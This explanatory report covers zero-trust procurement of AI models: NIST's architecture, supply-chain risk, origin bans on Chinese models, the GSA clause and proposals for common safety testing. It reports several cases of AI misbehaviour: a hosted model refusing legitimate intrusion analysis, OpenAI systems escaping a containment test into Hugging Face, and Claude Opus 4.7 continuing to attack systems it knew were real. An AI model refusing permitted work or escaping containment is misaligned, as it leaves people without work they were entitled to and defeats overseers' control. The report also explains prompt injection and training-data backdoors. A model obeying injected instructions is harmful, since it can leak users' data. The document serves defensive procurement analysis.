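# Zero-Trust Procurement of AI Models

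## What zero trust means when the product is an AI model

In zero-trust procurement, an organisation buying and deploying an AI model treats the model's files, its behaviour and the tools it can use as untrusted until someone produces evidence about each. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Organisations buy these models from suppliers in several countries and increasingly connect them to their own databases, code and payment systems.

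The term "zero trust" comes from network security, where it means checking each access request against current evidence rather than granting access based on location, ownership or past approval. The idea predates the current generation of AI, and its history explains why buyers adopt it and where it doesn't suit AI models.

### From the perimeter to the single request

For a long time, security staff defended the edge of the network. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone who got past it could reach most of what lay behind. Kindervag (2010), then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, compared this arrangement to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft middle. His report, *No More Chewy Centers*, gave zero trust its name.

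His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker whose employer supplied software to the three big US credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, so the thieves he worked with never had to break through a firewall. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that went on downloading reports for two years after he left the job in 2000. The US government estimated the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. Neither the employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one of the bureaus, discovered the theft from its bills and from complaints.

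Kindervag drew three rules from cases like this. Organizations should secure access to every resource, wherever the request originates. They should give each user the least privilege the job requires and enforce that limit. They should also inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. He objected to firewalls shipping with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", because a label could not establish whether traffic deserved trust. He acknowledged that some of these ideas had precedents. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, had argued since 2004 that location on a network should earn less trust.

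In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the idea into a reference architecture, Special Publication 800-207. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, explain the old weakness with an airport. Passengers clear one checkpoint and then mill about the terminal, all trusted to the same degree. Zero trust shrinks that shared area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects. In plain words, their seven tenets are these:

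1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same security, whether it starts inside the office network or outside it.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. The decision depends on a policy that takes in current facts, such as who is asking, the state of the device, and sometimes the time of day or past behaviour.
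5. The organisation monitors the security of every device and program it owns or connects to, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and recur while access lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describes example builds that the agency developed with 24 collaborators.

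Three components handle each access request. The policy engine determines whether to allow or refuse it. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and passes or blocks traffic.

Rose and colleagues give the example of someone with a company laptop who wants to open the human resources database. Software on the laptop, which is one half of the enforcement point, catches the request and sends it to the administrator, which forwards it to the engine. The engine evaluates the employee's account and privileges, whether the laptop runs patched and approved software, the minimum requirements for this database, reports of current attacks, and in some designs a record of how the employee usually works. If the engine approves the request, the administrator gives the laptop and a gateway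 in front of the database (the other half of the enforcement point) the address, port and session key for an encrypted connection, which then opens between them. The administrator closes the connection when the work is done, the session times out, or the employee fails to log in again when prompted. A request for a different resource starts the process again.

### Why a correct identity is not enough

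Almost everything in that sequence concerns who is asking, from what device, and for which resource, with much less about what the requester does next. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker who has the credentials and laptop of a real human resources employee may still get into the employee database. The architecture keeps that attacker from moving further into the network, and it may flag an unusual pattern of access.

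Now suppose that an AI assistant makes the request. Its account is genuine, its software is up to date, and the policy allows it to read staff records so that it can answer questions about leave. One record contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to copy all salaries into its next email. If the assistant complies, it sends the salaries outside the organization even though each identity check worked as designed.

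Security practice long treated permission as a substitute for trust. Designers expected an authorised party to behave predictably once inside, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of interactions among AI agents, which are models that run with some independence and call tools to carry out a task. Predictable behaviour was a shaky assumption for people, as Cummings showed, and it is a weaker one for models. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An operator can reduce much of this random variation. Arguably the larger difficulty is that a model accepts any text, and no test covers more than a tiny fraction of the inputs it may receive.

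Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, reach the same conclusion about agents on supercomputing clusters. Checking who requests access, and in what context, is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can take control of a correctly authenticated agent. They call this a hijacked authorised agent.

The founders of zero trust saw this problem. Kindervag wanted organisations to verify that users were doing the right thing, so he insisted on inspecting traffic. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. But more now depends on the unchecked part. Every secure system has a trusted computing base, the set of parts whose failure breaks the security of the whole. According to the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), AI systems have added model behaviour, retrieved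 content and the authority of agents to that base without bringing any of the three under verification.

A buyer of an AI model needs protection from the model as well as ways to protect it from other people. A good deal of advice headed "zero trust for AI" covers only the latter. TechTarget's *How to implement zero trust for AI* is typical. It sensibly tells organisations to treat models as high-value assets, encrypt them, and limit who may query or modify them. In NIST's vocabulary, this advice treats the model as a resource that others request access to, while a buyer must also treat it as a subject that makes requests of its own.

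Some organisations already work this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, uses the term "containment-based trust" for treating the model as untrusted and relying on the architecture around it, which isolates the model, masks the data and checks the outputs with a separate component. One interviewee, who runs AI services on a national government's platform for citizens, takes this approach, though he said his organisation had no AI policies. The study adds that containment is expensive because it requires duplicate models, segregated data and more complicated infrastructure.

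### What the buyer receives

A buyer of an AI model receives several parts, and can examine some of them far more easily than others.

Most of a model artifact is weights, often many gigabytes of numbers. The artifact also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes and turns output units back into text, and a configuration file, which records the model's shape and default settings. Any adapters are part of it too. These are small additional sets of weights that adjust the model for a particular task. Some artifacts also include custom code that must run before the model loads. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) puts a production model that needs such code on the top step of a four-step scale of authority, level with a tool that holds an organisation's cloud credentials.

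An artifact does nothing until serving software loads the weights and answers requests. That software brings its own risks. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, according to guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries. Prompts give the model standing instructions about its role. Tools are outside functions the model can call, such as a database query, a code runner or a payment system.

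Otsuka and colleagues usefully divide this list between the model and the agent. The model is the trained artifact, which stays the same until someone retrains it. The agent is a particular deployment of the model, with a prompt, permissions and credentials that can change from one task to the next. They argue that most identity-related weaknesses arise in the agent, and that an attacker can exploit them without touching the weights. An organisation that approves only the model has therefore not approved the agent's prompt, permissions and credentials, which change more often.

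How much a buyer can inspect depends on where the model runs. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a cloud provider's machines, and the buyer uses it over a network.

| Part | Open-weight model, run by the buyer | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The buyer holds the files, can fix the exact version, and can test them without limit | The buyer sees outputs only, and depends on the supplier for notice of changes |
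| Tokenizer, configuration, adapters | Open to inspection | Mostly out of sight |
| Serving software | The buyer chooses it, and has to patch it | The supplier runs it; the buyer relies on contracts and audit reports |
| Prompts | The buyer writes and sees all of them | The buyer writes some; the supplier may add others |
| Tools | The buyer decides what to connect | The buyer decides, except for tools built into the service |
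| Training data | Usually unavailable, beyond what the developer discloses | Usually unavailable, beyond what the developer discloses |

A buyer who has the weights can confirm that the file has not changed since yesterday, but cannot tell from reading the numbers how the model will respond to a given sentence. The open-weight label also does not settle which column applies. If a buyer reaches an open-weight model through somebody else's servers, the model is effectively hosted, and the buyer has no direct way to confirm that those servers run the published files. Brandes similarly excludes hosted services from his framework because the customer consumes a service and no discrete object crosses the boundary. The row for tools is nearly the same in both columns, because a buyer can still decide what a hosted model may access, regardless of what it cannot learn about the model.

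In 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of models, during a test that was supposed to contain them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with a hosted US model, Just Security reports, but the model refused because its guardrails classed the requests as hacking. Staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, which they ran on their own infrastructure. A single episode is little evidence of the general safety of either model, but it does show that a supplier's restrictions on a hosted model can block a customer's legitimate work in an emergency.

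### Files, behaviour and tools

A model can harm its buyer in three places, and evidence about one of them is poor evidence about the others.

A model file can itself be malicious. Some formats for saving models can carry executable code, so an attacker can post a file online containing malware that runs when a user loads the model. Research from 2025, cited by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, found that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms and that security checks were missing them.

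A model can behave harmfully even when its files are exactly what the supplier meant to ship. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reports from documentation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that the model kept attacking production systems after it had identified them as real. The supplier was well known and nobody had tampered with the weights. Someone can also deliberately plant bad behaviour in a model as a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model performs normally on every other input, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

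When a model can use tools, its bad output can turn into action. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads and the model follows them, as in the salary example above. Li and colleagues describe a version in which an attacker compromises a tool so that it returns hidden instructions along with its normal results. On a shared cluster, an agent that works on one project typically inherits its user's access to all of that user's projects, so the instructions can lead it to data unrelated to its task. This is a threat model and not a reported theft, but the underlying weakness is general. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions from outside the model, points out that models that use tools act on text they cannot authenticate.

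The division matters because buyers routinely treat one kind of evidence as a substitute for another. A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the publisher signed it, but does not rule out a backdoor that was already there. A good test result describes the model's outputs, not the code that runs while the file loads. Tight limits on tools reduce what a hijacked model can do, but they do not protect a person who acts on its incorrect advice.

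### Where purchasing grants trust without evidence

Kindervag's complaint about the port labelled "trusted" has a close relative in the purchasing department, where four kinds of label do similar work.

Brand is the most respectable of them. The Australian guidance recommends trusted and reputable providers as a simple and effective way to lower the risk of a tampered model, but adds that some risk remains and that organisations should treat everything sourced from the web as untrusted. That seems right, because a company's reputation is some evidence of how carefully it handles its files, but weak evidence of how a particular model will respond to an input the company never tried.

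A model's popularity adds to the pressure on an organisation to admit it, meaning to permit it for a defined use, but gives no grounds for defending that decision later. Brandes observes that a package with millions of downloads may still be unfit for direct use, while an obscure one may qualify if it arrives through a controlled route with a fixed version.

A benchmark score is evidence only about the version the developer tested, on the questions in the benchmark. A model with a high average score can still behave terribly on a rare input. Suppliers commonly publish scores in a model card, a document that also describes the model's training data and intended use. Otsuka and colleagues classify the model card as a disclosure and not a credential, because nothing in it proves cryptographically that the deployed model is the one it describes. This lack of proof is a serious problem for a hosted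 model, because the supplier can replace the model without changing its address.

Purchasing departments use questionnaires to assess suppliers. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) contrast trust based on what people assert in forms with trust based on evidence collected continuously from running systems. They add that gathering evidence by hand for a security certificate typically takes more than a hundred hours of staff time per audit, and that any later change to the system can make the result inaccurate. They are promoting a framework to replace the forms, so their claims warrant some caution, but the timing problem exists regardless of their framework, because a questionnaire records only what the supplier's staff believed on the day they filled it in. NIST's airport example has the same flaw, since passengers are checked once at the entrance and generally trusted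 afterwards.

Buyers and governments disagree about what should replace these labels. One camp would exclude suppliers by country or ownership, arguing that a hostile state could use a supplier for its own ends whatever the supplier's files look like. A second would give all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, the same safety tests and approve any that pass. Just Security favours such a testing requirement over a ban on Chinese models. Zero-trust procurement sets controls according to the workload, meaning one defined use of a model with its data, users and tools. A model with authority to move money must therefore meet much stricter requirements than the same model summarising public documents.

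## The case for excluding suppliers by country or ownership

Some governments would refuse a model because of where its maker is based, before anyone inspects or tests it. There is a serious argument for this, even though it looks like the sort of label that Kindervag complained about. For one kind of threat, the evidence a zero-trust buyer asks for may be impossible to produce.

### Compulsion, concealment and speed

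The argument for exclusion starts with the law that governs the supplier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese AI company may have honest managers and strong commercial reasons to ship an uncompromised product, but still have no dependable way to refuse an order from the security services. A good record is weak evidence of how the company will act in the future, because it may not have received such an order yet.

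The risk from a state-directed supplier is greater because backdoors can be hidden. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites research by the US developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. A developer acting on a state's orders would control all of the training, so it would not need to slip documents into someone else's data. The finished model could pass the leading safety benchmarks with a backdoor in place. Fedasiuk concludes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. If he is right, a clean test result should barely reassure a buyer who already suspects the supplier, and the buyer has to consider instead who had the motive and the means to plant one.

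Testing also takes time, and suppliers keep releasing new versions. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, called for contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer thirty days of access to a major new version, and fifteen to a minor one, before withdrawing the old one (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). An agency that needs two months to test a model properly could lose the old version before it finished testing the new one. A rule based on the supplier's country or ownership can be applied to each new version without further testing.

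Such a rule is also easy to apply. A contracting officer with no training in machine learning can look up where a company is incorporated and who owns it. The rule is also harder to game than a known test, since a developer can train a model to do well on the test without changing the fact that the company is under Chinese jurisdiction. Where a comparable model from a friendlier country is available, the buyer gives up little by refusing the Chinese one, so refusal can make sense even without a high chance of sabotage.

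Some buyers, though, would give up more than a little by excluding Chinese models. Fedasiuk reports that these models grew from one percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, which he attributes to competitive performance, lower cost and more permissive licences. He also reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This popularity also increases the potential harm, because a backdoor in a widely used model would reach many buyers at once.

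### Kaspersky and the connected car

The United States had acted on this reasoning before anyone applied it to language models. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, from selling its security software to Americans. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September.

The department based its decision on Russian jurisdiction over Kaspersky and on the privileged access that antivirus software has to a customer's machine, not on how well the software caught viruses. Such software reads every file, usually with administrator rights, and takes regular updates from its maker. Under pressure from Moscow, Kaspersky could in principle copy files, install malicious code, or withhold an update while a new virus spread. The company had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department concluded that only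 a prohibition would remove the risk. That makes sense if the worry is about a future order from Moscow rather than the present code. The department still let Kaspersky sell training and threat intelligence, which need no privileged access.

The connected-vehicles rule that the same department issued in January 2025 covers the systems that connect a passenger car to outside networks and the software that drives it, rather than named companies. If a supplier has a sufficient link to China or Russia, manufacturers may not sell cars in the United States with its covered software from the 2027 model year, or its covered hardware from the 2030 model year. Origin still decides the outcome, but only for technology that the department had already judged could do serious harm through remote control or data collection, so the rule does not cover parts such as Chinese seats or windscreens.

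The Kaspersky reasoning applies almost perfectly to a hosted Chinese model. Fedasiuk notes that each request to a hosted model includes the user's question, background data and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on that service sends pieces of its own code to China with every call, even if nobody has planted anything in the model. *Large Language Models*, by lawyers in the US Air Force JAG Corps, describes the same concern about the DeepSeek chatbot, which stores its data on servers in China.

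The argument applies much less well to downloaded weights. If a buyer runs DeepSeek's weights on a machine with no route to the internet, DeepSeek can't read the prompts or push an update. The remaining risk is whatever the developer put into the weights before publishing them, so the case for excluding a self-hosted open-weight model rests almost entirely on the possibility of a hidden backdoor.

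The poisoning research complicates the case for exclusion. If 250 documents are enough, an outsider might poison an American model by posting documents where American developers collect their training data. Fedasiuk himself writes that this first problem is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". A state that controls the developer can still poison a model more easily than an outsider can, since it can choose its trigger and use the whole training process. That is a reason to be more suspicious of some suppliers, but a weak reason to worry less about the others.

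### What binds buyers now, and what is still a bill

Most of the bans in force concern DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state government devices in early 2025, and Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove it that February. These measures mainly cover the app and the hosted service on official devices, where the argument from jurisdiction is strongest.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, off the department's systems. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI in defence work.

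The rest are proposals. Fedasiuk, writing in April 2026, described two bills then before Congress. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act covers federal devices, and the No Adversarial AI Act would extend prohibitions across the operations of all federal agencies. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 defines "derivative models" as models built from another model. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), followed in October 2026. Neither of these later proposals is a current duty for buyers, because the Senate provision can change or disappear when the House and Senate reconcile their defence bills, and the House bill has to pass both chambers.

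### The General Services Administration's clause

The fullest attempt to write an origin rule into ordinary contracts is the GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which went through three versions in 2026.

The agency issued the first on 6 March, for its Multiple Award Schedule, a large programme of standing contracts that federal agencies order from. The draft required contractors to use "only American AI Systems", which it defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. It did not distinguish between Chinese and Canadian entities, or between a product's main model and a minor library.

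Industry objected at once. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) argued that even companies with US headquarters use global cloud infrastructure, train on international data, employ developers overseas and rely on open-source components from international communities. Taken literally, the draft would probably have excluded most American models too. A tiered rule that treated incidental, supporting and core uses of a foreign component differently would have met much of this objection while keeping a strict standard for the model itself.

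The GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The agency published a second draft on 17 June. The accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), asked for comments by 3 August and left open whether the agency would then use formal rulemaking or a quicker route.

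This draft dropped the ban. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors instead had to "maximize" their use of large language models that US-incorporated entities develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. The models could include incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, as long as these introduced no security or foreign-control risk. The agency still asked commenters whether the clause adequately addressed the risk that foreign owners might covertly change a model, and through it the government's data or decisions, while the company on the contract stayed the same.

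The replies show that an ownership rule is a poor fit for models that anyone can download. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership. But it called the "flow-down" duties, which a main contractor must pass on to its suppliers, unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish files for anyone to use and may never learn that a federal contractor has used them. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software firms, wanted the GSA to exempt open-weight developers who host no service. It also asked the agency to tie the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the government data involved, and to replace the absolute language on foreign components with a risk-based standard.

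The GSA issued the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its normal purchasing regulation without completing a rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* says it will remain policy until the agency rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow.

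| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out |
| Rule on origin | Use only American AI systems | Maximise use of models from US entities free of foreign control | Maximise use of US systems protected against foreign government control or compelled disclosure |
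| Foreign components | Prohibited | Permitted if incidental and free of security or foreign-control risk | No need to pass origin terms down to fully open models or open components |
| Foreign requirements | Disclose changes made to comply with non-US-federal or commercial frameworks | Disclose changes made to comply with rules other than US federal ones | Disclose changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |

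The flat ban on foreign AI lasted from March to June and never took effect. A preference for American systems and a duty to disclose foreign influence remain. The preference clause now mentions "compelled disclosure" of government data, which is closer to the argument about intelligence law than the term "American AI Systems" was.

The treatment of open models is odder. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that contractors need not pass requirements about origin, ownership or foreign control down to a "Fully Open Model" or an "Open-LLM Component". According to FedScoop, a fully open model is one whose architecture, weights, code and data are all published. Models released with only their weights are not exempt. DeepSeek and Qwen have not released the training data for their best-known models, so those models would not qualify, and neither would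 many American open-weight models. This makes some sense, because outsiders can at least search published training data for poison. But the clause now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and a developer whose weights run on the contractor's own machines handles none. Nvidia asked for something close to this over the summer, when its external affairs chief wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

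For a contractor who builds on a Chinese open-weight model, the disclosure duty may be the requirement that matters most in practice. Fedasiuk notes that Beijing requires Chinese models to censor outputs it considers a threat to social stability, so the contractor would presumably have to report that the model was configured to meet a foreign government's requirements. On a plain reading, the duty would also cover an American model that its developer had adjusted to comply with a European law. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor who integrates somebody else's model may depend on that model's supplier to learn about any such change. The buyer's protection against a compromised supplier would then depend partly on what the supplier chooses to report.

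### An American supplier shut out

The US government's dispute with Anthropic, an American company, was about how its models could be used, not foreign control. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

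Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the GSA's March draft in the aftermath of this break. The draft contained a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred an AI system from refusing work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues record that the agency dropped both terms in June, along with the ban on foreign components.

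Anthropic sued, and in March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge, declined to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully. The Association for Competitive Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, and in August it cited the dispute to the GSA as a sign that arbitrary termination of AI contracts was a real danger.

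None of this refutes the argument about Chinese intelligence law. An official could think the Anthropic designation absurd and still want DeepSeek off government machines. But the episode shows how loosely a government can use its power to exclude suppliers. The designation followed a disagreement over terms of use, and even an agency that had tested Claude thoroughly and found it sound had to stop using it. Any buyer who relies on one supplier risks losing access in the same way, wherever the supplier is based.

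The argument from jurisdiction applies to whichever state the buyer distrusts, so a European ministry could also use it against American companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel American providers to hand over data they hold abroad. The ministry may reasonably trust American courts more than Chinese ones, but it is then comparing how likely and how harmful an order would be, rather than applying a simple rule about foreign control.

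### How far a ban can follow a model

An antivirus program has one maker and becomes less effective when updates stop, so the Commerce Department could cripple Kaspersky's American business by setting a date for updates to end. An open-weight model keeps working without updates, and anyone who has the files can alter them and publish the result under another name.

Developers usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1 1776. Most of the information in that model comes from DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek has also released models that it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on text that R1 had written. Those models' weights originated in the United States, but a Chinese company trained them last. A rule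 against Chinese models would admit R1 1776 and exclude DeepSeek's Llama models if it were based only on who published them, but would do the reverse if it were based on where the weights originated.

A legal definition of "derivative" has to settle such cases, and the two simplest definitions are both bad. If it covers only the original files, a reseller can briefly fine-tune a banned model and sell it as American. If it covers every descendant, it includes what Fedasiuk estimates are thousands of models from developers with no connection to Chinese security services, which is partly why he opposes an outright ban. A rule about weights can also miss models made by distillation, a common technique in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model may copy much of the older one's behaviour without sharing any of its weights.

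A buyer needs to know whether a backdoor would survive modification of the original model, and this has little to do with legal ancestry. An adapter leaves the original weights in place, so a backdoor in them may well remain. A compressed copy is still substantially the same model. Heavy retraining may or may not remove a backdoor, and the developer who did the retraining usually can't tell because it doesn't know the trigger.

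Products with mixed components raise a similar difficulty. A product from an American company might combine an American model, a French search component, a Chinese model that only sorts documents, and open-source libraries by volunteers in thirty countries. An origin rule is no longer easy to apply to such a product, because somebody has to trace every part and decide which ones count. The connected-vehicles rule avoided much of this work by leaving out most open-source software. That gap was tolerable for cars, but the same exemption for AI would leave out some of the models that most worry supporters of exclusion.

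Fedasiuk observes that DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms, and that users can route requests for the hosted versions through intermediaries. A government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can forbid its own agencies and contractors to use them, which is a more modest and more achievable aim.

Fedasiuk's own proposals mostly concern where data is processed and where models are distributed. He would have suppliers disclose where they process and store users' data. For contractors who handle sensitive government information, he would prohibit any model that processes data on servers located in, or accessible to, a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. He would also require models on US clouds to meet minimum safety scores, which is closer to the view that all suppliers should face the same test. The server rule keeps the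 strongest part of the argument from compulsion, since it covers a hosted Chinese service without requiring proof of a backdoor, and it applies regardless of which model a product was derived from. It also lets a contractor run Qwen on its own isolated machines, which anyone who believes backdoors can be undetectable will not accept.

Anyone who believes this has to support a ban on the weights themselves, which requires better records than most organisations keep. A weights file carries no reliable mark of its country of origin. Someone can rename it, convert it to another format, or merge it with another model, so an agency enforcing the ban has to know which models it runs and what their makers built them from.

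## The case for approving any model that passes a common test

A laboratory can test a model without knowing whether it was derived from another. It can run the same attacks against DeepSeek's own weights, an American company's altered copy of them, and a model whose maker denies having copied anything, and compare the results. Supporters want a public body to do the testing, publish its findings, and set one standard for all models, foreign or domestic, open or closed.

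### What the test would measure

The main recent proposal is *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security on 17 August 2026 and written by someone who used to lead AI diplomacy at the US State Department. A month earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a cheap and very capable open-weight model. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government measure how easily users can talk a model out of its restrictions (a "jailbreak"), how easily outsiders can hijack an agent built on it, and how often it obeys a prompt injection. The tests would also check for backdoors and for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The government and American developers would use the results to set thresholds, and a model that met them "would be considered safe".

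Some of these are much easier to measure than others. A tester can count how many of a thousand hidden instructions a model obeys, but a failed search for a backdoor doesn't show that there isn't one. The political measure refers to a foreign adversary, so an American model with an American slant passes by definition. A government may have good reasons to single out foreign adversaries, but doing so makes the test less neutral than it first appears. The measure also matters little to a company that wants to sort invoices.

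The author is also not neutral about the outcome. The article concludes that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. The author wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" by tightening export controls on chips and imposing sanctions on companies that distil American models. These views don't make the proposed measurements wrong, and a published threshold would bind American suppliers too. But American developers would help write a standard that their Chinese competitors have to meet, so Moonshot could reasonably ask to see the American models' results as well as its own.

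Just Security's earlier article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes a similar case without the campaign against Chinese developers. Under its proposal, any model that passed a common test could enter the US market, and regulators could withdraw it if later testing found a flaw. The article treats a rule against Chinese models alone as protectionism and suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually be the best tester. It adds that China already screens every public AI model, foreign or domestic, before release.

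The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control. These are mostly dangers to the public, and buyers have other concerns. For example, a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon could still obey instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice.

### From guidance to a contract condition

NIST can publish a testing standard under its existing powers but can't force anyone to follow it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the standard take the same route as SP 800-171, another NIST document. SP 800-171 began as guidance on protecting controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret) and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the testing standard first, to satisfy their customers and auditors, and federal purchasing would follow.

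The precedent is more encouraging about adoption than about checking. NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015, and the Defense Department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. For years the department relied largely on contractors' own reports of their compliance. It began writing its programme for verifying those reports, partly through outside assessors, into contracts only in November 2025.

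A contractor that falls short of SP 800-171 can change its own systems, for example by adding a second login step. But if the model it chose fails a prompt-injection test, the contractor usually can't repair the model and has to find another or wait for the developer to fix it.

Test results would also support legal restrictions. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting certain models or sending traffic to their developers, under the powers it used against Kaspersky and Chinese connected cars. The results would help it decide which models, developers and uses to cover. The author expects a rule based on published evidence to persuade allies and survive a court challenge more easily than a ban issued without such evidence. But those powers apply only to technology linked to foreign adversaries, so a Chinese model that failed could face a ban, while an American model with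 the same score would lose only customers and contracts.

### Why one tester could serve many buyers

The economic argument for public testing doesn't depend on anyone's view of China. If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000 and a thousand hospitals each ran one on the same model, they would spend $500 million to get much the same answer. In practice, most would skip the evaluation. No hospital has much reason to pay for a test and publish the result, since the other 999 would benefit for free.

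Most buyers also lack the staff and equipment to test a model themselves. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte, so just running the model requires many expensive processors working together. A public laboratory can spread that cost over everyone who reads its report.

Someone still has to pay the laboratory that runs the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the developers or by firms they choose, and proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The worry is justified, because the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the big AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

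Charging suppliers works especially badly for open-weight models, because their developers may earn nothing from a particular buyer and have little reason to pay to reassure that buyer. But anyone can test downloaded weights without the developer's permission, so public money would solve most of the problem for these models. Testing a hosted model takes the supplier's cooperation as well as money, which is one reason Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting.

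### The American tester

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of NIST. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but most documents about its work use the older name.

Leading American companies have agreed to submit models for government testing before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) explains that CAISI oversees a task force from several agencies, which tests for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements are voluntary, and the government has not disclosed their details.

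This work can be far from a buyer's needs. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, an October benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre to measure how much a model helps with potentially dangerous work. Scale has tried it on roughly 30 models. The results may matter a great deal to national security, but a bank choosing a model to draft loan letters will learn little from them.

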